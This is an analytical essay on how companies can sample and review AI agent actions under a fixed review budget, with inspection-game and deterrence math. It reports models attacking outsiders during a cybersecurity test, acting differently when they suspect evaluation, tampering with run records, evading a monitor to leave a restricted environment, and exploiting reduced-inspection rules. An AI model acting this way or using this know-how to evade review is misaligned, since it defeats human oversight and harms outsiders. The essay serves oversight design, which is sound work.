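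That signal can come from the inputs, which the company sees without paying for labels. In Cao's method, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, but the alarm depends only on the labels. If the harmful change also shifts the inputs, the method removes the 1/b wait, leaving a delay of about ln A/h. Cao proves this result for one simple statistical model of the inputs.

Cao also tested the method on US census data, using models trained in California and then applied in other states. When a harmful change shifted the inputs, the best of three label-only controls took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as Cao's method to detect it. But when errors rose and the inputs stayed the same, the trigger often failed to detect the change. In the hardest case, it detected nothing within 200,000 rounds in any of the 500 runs. The main label-only method missed the change in two runs, and a hybrid that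 also sampled without waiting for a trigger missed it in 49.

The trigger requested nearly all the labels even when a shift was harmless. The income model's error rate fell from 17.1% in California to 14.9% in Washington, DC, but the inputs looked different, so the trigger requested more than 99.7% of the labels. In Alaska it requested about 99.98%. For the company, a new customer with unusual but easy tasks could lead the trigger to request nearly 100,000 reviews a day.

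A cap on reviews would prevent this. The limit on false alarms would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how many labels people provide, but detection would be slower. The company could also slow the agents until reviewers had checked enough of the new work, as it would under a continuous sampling plan.

### When the monitor shares the agent's blind spots

The main objection to all these methods is that the monitor may miss the same errors as the agent, especially if both use the same underlying model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that monitors that are themselves agents have the same reliability problems as the agents they supervise. Rule-based monitors are more predictable but cover fewer new kinds of failure. According to the paper, a key challenge is designing monitors that fail independently of agents.

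If the monitor never flags some kind of error, using its scores to choose reviews makes that error harder to find. With 500 random reviews a day, the error occurs 200 times on average before reviewers see it. Moving 300 of those reviews to flagged actions raises the average to 490, and if reviewers check only flagged actions, they never see the error. Moving only 75 raises the average to about 230, which seems acceptable because reviewers find more than five times as many errors overall.

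Using several monitors doesn't necessarily help, because they can agree and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues simulated three AI judges scoring 10,000 items, with people checking about 20%. Sending people the items on which the judges disagreed was markedly worse than choosing items uniformly at random. Choosing items by the judges' own uncertainty did about as well as random choice. The best practical rule used earlier human labels to learn which verdicts were hard to predict, and it needed about 10% fewer labels than random choice.

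They also reversed how all three judges responded to one important feature on the same 8% of items. The confidence intervals remained valid because every item still had a known chance of human review. But half of the outcomes in the simulation were positive, so people saw many of the judges' mistakes. When errors are rare, the intervals may be valid but too wide to reveal a blind spot.

The objection therefore rules out letting a monitor choose every review, but not letting it choose some. The danger also grows as engineers fix the errors that reviewers find. Suppose they reduce the flagged errors from 700 a day to 100, while the 300 missed errors remain. Flagged errors have fallen by 86%, but total errors by only 60%, and the monitor's recall has dropped from 70% to 25%. If reviewers check 200 unflagged actions a day, the only evidence of those 300 errors is the one they find every day or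 two.

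## Agents that respond to inspection

Factory sampling depends on a bolt having the same flaw whether or not an inspector measures it. This lets the inspected bolts represent the rest and makes last month's record useful for predicting next month's. But an AI agent's errors can depend on the inspection itself. Training on review results may shape those errors, the agent may behave differently when it appears to be observed, or it may choose to err where review is weakest.

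### Training on review results

Training can adapt an agent to its reviewers even if the agent never reasons about them. If developers reward work that passes review and penalise work in which reviewers find errors, work with errors that reviewers miss earns the same reward as correct work.

Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers check everything and catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. If training removes the share of each kind that reviewers caught, 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones remain. Actual errors fall by 55%, from 200 to 90, but the errors reviewers find fall by 77%, from 110 to 25, because reviewers catch only 28% of the remaining errors.

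An agent can respond to inspection without intending to. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in the same narrow sense, to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely.

Training can also change the written reasoning that reviewers see. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over that reasoning.

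A company can protect its measurements by keeping some reviews out of training. If it uses its slowest and most careful reviews only to measure the agent, training does not directly reward the agent for getting errors past them.

### Behaviour under observation

In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

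In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered similar opportunities. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none.

The newer Claude models appear to have improved greatly, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment rather than to greater awareness of the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

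A model can also look worse than it is if it believes its targets are simulated, because it may then do things it wouldn't do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. Since awareness of being tested can bias the result in either direction, a company can't correct for it by scaling the result up or down.

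Agents are now commonly aware that they may be under evaluation. In 96% of rounds in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. The article also reports an OpenAI finding that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

To decide how far to trust a clean test, a company needs to know how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, which matters more than how often it suspects one. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour.

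Asking an agent what it would do cannot reliably replace reviewing what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident and edited the notes that Mythos 5 used to continue its task. With 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the test, the model still attacked in every run. When researchers asked it directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm.

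Järviniemi and colleagues think the likely cause is reasoning biased towards completing the task, perhaps because training rewarded completion. They call their evidence for this indirect. If they are right, the agent's behaviour is better explained by its training than by a plan to deceive its inspectors.

### The inspection game

An adversarial agent chooses its errors to avoid detection, so its error rate depends on the review plan, and reviewers can't estimate it as a fixed property. Economists and arms-control analysts study this situation as an inspection game.

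In the simplest version, the agent either follows a rule or violates it, and the company either reviews the action or doesn't. A review costs the company k. An unreviewed violation gives the agent a gain g and costs the company h. A review catches any violation and undoes the harm, and the agent suffers a penalty L, which includes the loss of g.

| | Company reviews | Company does not review |
|---|---|---|
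| Agent complies | agent 0, company −k | agent 0, company 0 |
| Agent violates | agent g − L, company −k | agent g, company −h |

Assume that L is larger than g and h is larger than k. Then no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the company always reviews, the agent does best to comply. Reviews are then a waste of money, so the company does best to stop. Once it stops, the agent does best to violate, which gives the company a reason to start again.

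In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. If the company reviews with probability q, a violation is worth g − qL to the agent, which is zero when q = g/L. If the agent violates with probability v, a review saves the company vh on average, which equals the review's cost, k, when v = k/h.

If reviews are randomised, the agent can't tell which actions people will check. Reviewing every 200th action covers the same fraction as a random 0.5% sample, but an agent that can count its actions could put all its violations among the other 199.

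### Committing to a policy first

Unfortunately, the equilibrium violation rate, k/h, doesn't depend on the penalty. If the company makes the penalty ten times larger, the review rate falls to a tenth of its previous level and the agent commits violations as often as before.

Agarwal and colleagues derive this result for an AI system in which a "solver" produces answers and an "auditor" decides which ones to check. The auditor also incurs a penalty for a false accusation. The equilibrium violation rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs, while the solver's penalty affects only the amount of auditing. Reviews that use fewer resources or larger rewards for catching errors would therefore reduce violations, but harsher penalties for the solver wouldn't.

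The company can avoid this result by committing in advance to review slightly more than g/L of all actions, whatever the agent does. Violating is then no longer worthwhile for the agent, so it complies. The table assumes 100,000 actions a day, $2 per review and $100 of harm per missed violation.

| | Reviews a day | Violations a day | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, L = 20g | 5,000 | 2,000 | $200,000 |
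| No commitment, L = 200g | 500 | 2,000 | $200,000 |
| Commitment, L = 20g | just over 5,000 | 0 | about $10,000 |
| Commitment, L = 200g | just over 500 | 0 | about $1,000 |

Without commitment, the company pays as much as it would to review every action. With commitment, a tenfold penalty cuts its cost by 90%.

The commitment is hard to keep because once the agent complies, reviewers find nothing month after month, and a manager will be tempted to give them other work. The company then drifts back towards the first two rows. A written minimum review rate with its own budget is harder to abandon than one set each quarter from recent findings.

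*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies commitment in a richer setting, where many people make claims and an agency audits some of them. One example is a US benefit limited to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency commits to an audit policy, and the claimants then settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. Das and colleagues prove that under a fixed policy, larger penalties or cheaper audits can only help the agency. This is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' result, because the auditor in Agarwal's model does not commit to a policy.

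They also find that an agency does no better by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the overall pattern of claims, under two assumptions. The first is a technical condition they call insensitivity, and the second is that each claimant is too small to affect the overall pattern. A small claimant responds only to the audit rates that finally apply, so the agency could have announced those rates from the start.

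Part of this carries over to AI agents, and it suggests that a company can deter strategic behaviour as well with a simple published audit rate as with a complex, responsive rule. The near-optimal policies also audit larger payments more often, so that every tempting false claim has almost the same expected gain. With a $20,000 penalty, deterring a false claim worth $100 takes a 0.5% audit rate, and deterring one worth $1,000 takes a 5% rate.

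However, the assumption of many small claimants fits AI agents poorly. A company's agents may all be copies of one model that behave alike, so their joint behaviour can change the review rate, and they can exploit a responsive rule. Responsive rules remain useful against ordinary drift, because drift is not strategic.

Commitment also works only if the agent's behaviour reflects the policy. A taxpayer can read about audit rates and fines, but an agent would have to learn the review rate from training or its instructions, and then act on it. If it acts as though nobody reviews a certain kind of task, the true rate has no deterrent effect on tasks of that kind.

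### What deterrence requires

A violation doesn't pay if

detection probability × penalty ≥ gain.

For sampled review, the detection probability is fs, where f is the sampling fraction and s is reviewer sensitivity. If f is 0.5% and reviewers are perfect, the penalty has to be at least 200 times the gain. The table gives the multiple for other cases, including the 13.6% sensitivity from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

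| Share of actions reviewed | Perfect reviewers | s = 70% | s = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 714 | 3,676 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 286 | 1,471 |
| 5% | 20 | 29 | 147 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.4 | 7.4 |

The last row could also describe an automated monitor that checks every action. If the monitor catches 70% of violations, the penalty needs to be only 1.4 times the gain, as long as the agent can't predict which violations the monitor will miss.

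An agent's gain from faking depends on its honest alternative. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who falls short of the lender's standard. The applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or inflate the reported assets at a cost of 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. If caught, the applicant loses 2 in total. The applicant fakes the report at a 5% audit rate but earns the credential at 40%. The deterrence condition puts the turning point at 0.4/2, or 20%.

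If the credential cost only 0.3, faking would save 0.1 and a 5% audit rate would be just enough. Similarly, an agent that can't finish a task gains less by pretending it has if it can report the failure with little penalty. But if giving up is too attractive, the agent may do little else. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver on its own, it abstained almost every time. Training a small coding model with an auditor, and adjusting the rewards of both during training, avoided this and cut false answers by up to 52%.

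Very large penalties make false accusations more harmful. In the earlier example where reviewers flag 1% of correct actions, more than half of the penalties would fall on correct work. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. Harsh penalties for correct work could also teach agents to avoid useful actions that reviewers tend to misread.

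### What can a penalty be for an AI agent?

The clearest way to penalize an agent for a violation is a negative reward in training. Agarwal and colleagues define a "deterrence margin" as the audit probability times the difference between the reward for passing and the reward after getting caught, minus the gain from misbehaving. Training pushes the agent towards compliance when this margin is positive, but towards violations when it is negative, even though every violation found is punished.

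At a 0.5% review rate, the signal is also very sporadic. An error that occurs 50 times during training has a 78% chance of never being penalized. Developers can solve this by checking far more of the work in training than a company can check in production, but it is an open question whether the lesson then carries over to production. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

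If nobody trains the agent after deployment, getting caught does not change the model. The company can still withdraw the agent's permissions, replace it or shut it down. These steps prevent further errors, but they deter only an agent that considers its own future when it acts. It would also be unwise to build an agent that cares enough about shutdown to be deterred, because it would have a reason to resist being shut down.

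The company can also penalise the team that configures the agents, but that pressure reaches the agents only through what the team changes.

Deterrence is weakest for a single decisive act. Let V be the value of everything the agent can still lose. The penalty can't exceed V, so deterrence requires

gain ≤ detection probability × V.

When the detection probability is 0.5%, a strategic agent would expect to profit from any act worth more than 0.5% of V. A large theft may exceed that threshold even if small repeated violations do not. If the act also removes the company's ability to respond, V is effectively zero and no review rate can deter it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti likewise cap penalties in their model, because limited liability or the law restricts penalties in practice.

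Requiring approval before an action helps because the agent loses its gain, g, whenever a reviewer recognises the violation. If reviewers recognise violations with probability s, deterring the agent takes an extra penalty of g(1 − s)/s. When reviewers catch 90% of violations, this is a ninth of the gain, compared with 199 times the gain under 0.5% random sampling with perfect reviewers. Even without a penalty, approval then blocks nine attempts in ten. But an agent that can keep trying has a 52% chance of getting at least one violation through in seven attempts, so the company should stop it after the first dangerous attempt.

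### How a clean record weakens review

Under the switching rules, ten accepted batches can reduce the company's daily sample from 500 to 200. The penalty required for deterrence then rises from 200 to 500 times the gain.

An adaptive agent could have a low error rate under normal inspection and a higher one under reduced inspection. It wouldn't need to see the review schedule. If the company gives agents more freedom when they qualify for reduced inspection, the disappearance of approval prompts would be enough to signal the change. Training could also link that signal to a lower chance of a penalty, even if the agent doesn't plan anything.

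Suppose agents make no errors for ten days, qualify for reduced inspection, and then make 10,000 errors in one day. Reviewers find about 20 errors in that day's sample of 200, reject the batch and return to normal inspection. After ten more clean days, the agents can qualify again. Tightened inspection never begins, because it requires two rejections within five batches. The average error rate over the cycle is 0.91%, below the AQL of 1%.

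The agents could also exploit the rules under normal inspection. They could have one such day in every five without triggering tightened inspection, which would give an average error rate of 2%.

A sensible manager would refuse reduced inspection after the first bad day, as the standard allows. Stopping the agents partway through that day would limit the damage further. Both protections depend on how the company responds to one alarming result, whereas the switching rules are triggered by repeated failures.

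The statistical bound from a clean record is still correct, but it covers only the period when the sampled actions took place. Ten days with 5,000 clean reviews put the error rate for those days below 0.06%, with 95% confidence. To apply that bound to the eleventh day, the company has to assume the agent will behave the same way.

Järviniemi and colleagues' results show how that assumption can fail without scheming. In their simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles rather than harm to outsiders. An agent like this may have a perfect record until the obstacles disappear.

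A clean record can't rule out a patient adversary either. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent is an adversary behaving well until review becomes lighter, and a 99% chance that it is an ordinary agent with an error rate of 0.1%. An ordinary agent would produce 5,000 clean reviews only 0.7% of the time, while the adversary would always do so. After those reviews, the chance that the agent is an adversary rises from 1% to 60%. If an ordinary agent's error rate were 0.01%, the chance would rise only to 1.6%. The starting chance and error rate are invented, but whatever their values, a clean record can't make an adversary that always behaves well during this period less likely.

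### A floor of random review

One response is to give every action a minimum chance of review, however good the agent's record. The company could still vary its review load above this minimum according to the switching rules. The minimum has to apply to actions that the monitor scores as safe and to agents that have gone years without an error, because an adversarial agent would expect the least attention there.

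A floor keeps the required penalty finite and commits the company to a minimum level of review that doesn't depend on recent results. It also makes a long series of violations risky. With a floor of 200 reviews a day and reviewers who catch 70% of errors, each violation has a 0.14% chance of detection. Reviewers have a 50% chance of catching at least one of 500 violations and a 94% chance of catching at least one of 2,000.

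The same random-review floor has a 0.14% chance of catching a single violation, and raising it to 500 reviews a day increases that chance only to 0.35%. Random review is therefore useful against an agent that must commit many violations to achieve anything, but nearly useless if one violation is enough.

### Choosing what to review after logging

The company can keep the selection unpredictable by waiting until the agents have acted to choose which actions to review. Each action goes into a log that the agents can't change. When the batch is complete, a separate program picks a random sample from it. An agent has no way to detect, while acting, whether people will review the action, because the sample hasn't been picked yet.

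The sample then represents the whole log, so the curve for (500, 10) holds for that day even if the errors cluster or an agent planned them, but it doesn't predict the next day.

This also avoids much of the problem with pre-release tests, because the reviewed actions are the ones that affected customers. A model in production may still suspect it is being tested, but how it acts then is part of what the company needs to measure.

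The guarantee covers only what is in the log. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to tamper with their own run records. The outside evaluator METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering their reasoning. A company should therefore use a separate system to record the actions, and make both the log and the random selection inaccessible to its agents.

People can also search stored logs again when they learn what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. After finding a fourth incident in that set, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet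 access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A random 0.5% sample of those transcripts would have required 2.4 million reviews and had only a 2% chance of including any of the four. The targeted search worked much better because internet access leaves recognisable traces. Random selection makes more sense for errors that nobody has thought to search for.

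Logging first can't help with actions that need approval in advance. The agent may notice the approval request or the wait, so its behaviour on those actions is weak evidence of how it behaves on other actions. The company still needs a random sample of the actions that go ahead without approval.

### Errors that look like correct work

Choosing the sample after the agent has acted makes a disguised error as likely to be reviewed as any other error, but doesn't help reviewers recognise it. If reviewers never recognise a certain kind of error, the probability of detecting it is zero at every sampling fraction.

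Average sensitivity is also too optimistic against an adversarial agent. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of one kind of error and 45% of another. A test with equal numbers of both would give an average sensitivity of 70%. An agent trying to avoid detection would make only the second kind, so the company should use 45% in its calculations. At a 0.5% review rate, this raises the required penalty from 286 to 444 times the gain.

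A misleading explanation can have the same effect as a deliberate disguise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating real people as simulated. They point to a separate incident at Anthropic, where an automated monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour because the model's reasoning made it seem justified. Other attacks came with no explanation to check, as only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the replay of the July incident, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

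AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. In the Institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

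In another experiment, models tried to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of rounds, so undetected successes made up about 16% of all rounds. The version tested was a pre-release model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

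Human reviewers who see only a list of actions are in much the same position as that monitor. Showing them the agent's reasoning may help, but a company shouldn't rely on an explanation from the agent under review. Reviewers can check a payment against the bank's record, or a deletion against the database's log. To deceive them, an agent would then have to falsify those records as well as its own account. These checks take extra minutes, which is manageable for a small random sample.

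## Dividing a fixed number of reviews: a worked plan

Approving dangerous actions, sampling at random, checking the monitor's flags and planting test errors all draw on the same 500 reviews a day. Two established rules for dividing reviews among classes of action can lead to nearly opposite allocations.

### Neyman allocation

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published his rule in 1934. Suppose class h contains Nₕ actions, reviewers sample nₕ of them, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the verdicts in that class. When the sample is a small part of each class, the estimated total number of errors has a variance of about

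Σ Nₕ²σₕ²/nₕ, summed over the classes.

One more review in class h lowers this by about Nₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². Ye and colleagues use the same reasoning to choose each new label. The variance is smallest when an extra review would save the same amount in every class, which happens when

nₕ is proportional to Nₕσₕ.

For yes-or-no verdicts, σ is √(p(1 − p)). Larger classes get more reviews, as do classes whose verdicts are harder to predict. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, counts this allocation method among the major advances in sampling theory.

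### Loss-based allocation

A company may care more about preventing damage than about knowing its error rate. On average, one review in a class prevents damage worth

p · s · D,

where D is the damage that catching an error avoids. Reviews go first to the class where this product is highest. The next review there is worth as much as the last, so the rule fills one class completely before starting on another.

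*Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains an all-or-none rule that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming based on the same logic. The rule is to inspect every item if the error rate exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a missed error, and otherwise to inspect none. One television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, although only 0.015% were defective and a bad one cost $30 to repair. The break-even rate was 1%, so the tests wasted nearly $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 0.05% and 0.1% of transactions were wrong, so checking them all saved money.

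Reviewing only some actions can cost the least when errors spread through later actions that nobody reviews. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review. Under Deming's rule, no actions would be reviewed, but because errors spread, the best policy is to review about a fifth of them.

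A review also prevents damage only if it changes what happens next. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared ways to choose cases for human review, with review budgets from 5% to 50% of cases. In one of three settings, ranking cases by how much human input was expected to improve the decision worked better at every budget than a ranking that ignored the human's likely response. It had no systematic advantage in a setting designed as a negative control.

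### Where the two rules disagree

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that about 0.8% of agent actions appear to be irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would have 800 irreversible actions and 99,200 routine ones. Suppose that both kinds have a 1% error rate, that an irreversible error costs $5,000 and a routine one $50, and that reviewing an action prevents the whole cost of an error.

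| | Neyman allocation | Loss-based allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of irreversible actions | 4 | 500 |
| Reviews of routine actions | 496 | 0 |
| Damage prevented per day | about $450 | $25,000 |
| Standard error of the estimated 1,000 errors | 445 | no valid estimate |

Neyman's formula does not account for damage, and a class with less than 1% of the actions can barely affect the overall error rate. The loss-based rule treats the error rate of each class as known, so a company following it would have no reviews that could reveal a doubling of routine errors. SPC for Excel warns that even "no inspection" means inspecting enough to know that the process is stable.

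The gap narrows if the company wants to estimate its daily damage instead of its error rate. Multiplying each class's standard deviation by the damage per error gives 223 reviews to the irreversible class and 277 to the routine one.

Under Deming's rule, the company should hire enough people to check all 800 irreversible actions, since each $2 review prevents $50 of expected damage, but with a fixed team it has to compromise.

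The IRS, the US tax agency, faces the same conflict and runs two audit programmes. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to measure how much tax goes unpaid, and targeted audits to recover money. In the paper's simulations on past audits, always choosing the returns with the highest predicted recovery did well on revenue but gave a substantially biased estimate of underpayment. Adding even a small random share greatly reduced the bias.

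### One way to divide the 500

The division below also combines targeted and random review. It is an illustration in round numbers, not a recommended standard.

- 300 reviews go to irreversible actions before they run, chosen at random from the day's 800.
- 100 go to completed actions, chosen at random from the whole stream.
- 70 go to actions chosen at random from the 2,000 that the monitor flags.
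- 30 go to seeded errors.

Assume for now that reviewers catch every error and that a program labels every irreversible action correctly.

The 300 approvals cover 37.5% of irreversible actions. Reviewers therefore first see a catastrophic error in this class on its 2.7th occurrence on average, compared with its 200th under 500 random reviews, and they see it in time to stop it. They have a 96% chance of stopping at least one of seven attempts. If 1% of irreversible actions are errors, reviewers stop an average of three of the eight each day.

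Detecting drift takes much longer with the 100 random reviews. At the cautious threshold of 11.5, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 29 days instead of six, and the agents make about 29,000 extra errors in that time instead of 6,000. With fewer reviews, the same threshold also produces fewer false alarms, so it can be lowered somewhat. Allowing one false alarm per 200 days, as before, shortens the delay to about 25 days. A sudden jump to 10% takes nearly two days to detect.

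The 70 flagged reviews find about 25 errors a day, compared with five from 500 random reviews. When the results are weighted to account for each action's chance of being reviewed, the 70 flagged and 100 random reviews together measure a day's error rate as precisely as about 320 random reviews would.

The 30 daily seeded errors measure reviewer sensitivity, s. If reviewers catch 70% of them, ten days of tests estimate s to within about five percentage points. A fall from 70% to 50% takes four or five days to detect at the cautious threshold. But reviewers may be less careful when approving actions than when reading a random sample, so the company needs tests in each queue. With ten tests a day in each of the three queues, the same fall in only one queue takes about 13 days to detect.

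Moving 100 reviews from approvals to random sampling would cut the delay in detecting drift from 29 days to 15. But an average of 4 irreversible catastrophic errors, up from 2.7, would have occurred by the time reviewers saw the first one. The change could still be a good trade if most of the company's irreversible actions are ordinary customer emails.

### Recomputing with weaker reviewers and wrong labels

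The table changes one assumption at a time. In the last column, the program labels one irreversible action in ten as routine.

| | 500 random reviews | The plan | Plan with s = 50% | Plan with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible catastrophic errors up to the first one caught | 200 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 on average |
| Irreversible errors stopped per day, out of 8 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Days to detect a rise from 1% to 2% | 6 | 29 | 59 | 29 |
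| Flagged errors found per day | 3.5 | 25 | 12 | 25 |
| Occurrences of an unflagged error labelled routine, up to the first one caught | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Concentrating reviews on irreversible actions still makes sense when reviewers are weak, because lower sensitivity reduces detection by random reviews just as much. With the 13.6% sensitivity of the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment, reviewers concentrating on irreversible actions would catch an irreversible catastrophic error after about 20 occurrences on average. Perfect reviewers doing 500 random reviews would catch one after 200.

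Missed errors affect drift detection more. The 59-day figure is correct only if the chart's baseline is the rate that reviewers report, which is 0.5% when they catch half of the errors. If the company instead sets the baseline at an AQL of 1%, a doubling of the true error rate raises the reported rate only to that baseline, so the chart can't detect the change. The seeded tests are worth their 30 reviews because the company can use the results to convert the reported rate into the true one.

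The table's average of 2.7 applies only if actions are mislabelled at random. Random mislabelling doesn't change the average because the 300 approvals are spread over 720 actions instead of 800, and the higher coverage of those actions, 41.7%, offsets the lack of approvals for the other 80. If the program always labels a certain kind of irreversible action as routine, and the monitor doesn't flag it, errors of that kind occur 1,000 times on average before a random review finds one.

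The opposite mistake can worsen the average more. If the program also labels 1% of routine actions as irreversible, 992 harmless actions join the 720 in the approval queue, and coverage falls to 17.5%. If it mislabels 7% of routine actions, coverage falls below 4%.

### How often labels are wrong

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) compares its own draft registry of labels for agents' tools with the hints that came with those tools. Of 98 tools labelled irreversible in the registry, 14 had no effect or were fully restorable according to the hints. Of 303 labelled as having no effect, 22 (7%) were irreversible according to the hints. These disagreements are not proven mistakes, because the registry is a draft. When one of the paper's authors reviewed 148 of the registry's labels with AI help, only 75 matched. The figures also count tools rather than actions, and a few tools may account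 for most actions.

People also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who judged 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A tool's name is often not enough to label an action. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk to each call together with its arguments, because the same tool can make a narrow query or export data in bulk. Circumstances also matter. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a file from a saved copy erased a colleague's later edits, and that reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft in two browsers but not in a third.

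The AWS guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules for the final decision on risk, because a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be manipulated into marking a dangerous request as safe.

Rules can take earlier steps into account. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under a rule that requires approval when an agent that has read data tries to send something out. The rule covered all 29 attack actions that they could trace, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes covered 18. It required only nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. It covered the 11 additional attack actions because it treated web requests as a possible way to leak data.

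But both rules asked for approval on more than a fifth of the calls in harmless runs. At that rate, the company would have over 21,000 actions a day awaiting approval, and 300 reviews would cover 1.4% of them. The share isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.8%, because these were benchmark tasks and the rules also covered many reversible changes. Still, the plan's strongest result depends on a short approval queue, so a company should count its own irreversible actions before adopting any such division.

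### What the plan leaves unprotected

Every day, 500 irreversible actions run without prior review. Five of the eight daily errors in this class take effect, and the first catastrophic one has a 62.5% chance of getting through. AWS advises usually blocking an action if no reviewer responds in time. No irreversible action would then run unreviewed, but the agents could take only 300 a day. A less drastic option is to choose the 300 by expected damage instead of at random. Reviewers would then check all of the largest payments and deletions, while most customer emails would go out unchecked.

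Silent errors among routine actions get less protection than before. If the monitor doesn't flag a leak and the program labels it routine, reviewers see it after 1,000 occurrences on average, five times as many as with 500 random reviews. Reid and colleagues would also send novel and low-confidence actions to people, which might catch some of these leaks, but the plan reserves no reviews for such actions.

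Small or local drift can go undetected for months. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.2% takes about 20 months to detect at the cautious threshold. If the error rate doubles in only one of ten equal processes, separate well-tuned charts, each using ten random reviews a day, take about four months to detect it.

The plan also has reviewers judge actions one at a time, so they can miss abandoned tasks and leaks spread over several steps. Each day, the company could review ten whole trajectories instead of 100 random actions, which would take about as long. Reviewers would then have some chance of noticing these failures, but detecting a doubling of the error rate would take about 44 days instead of 29.
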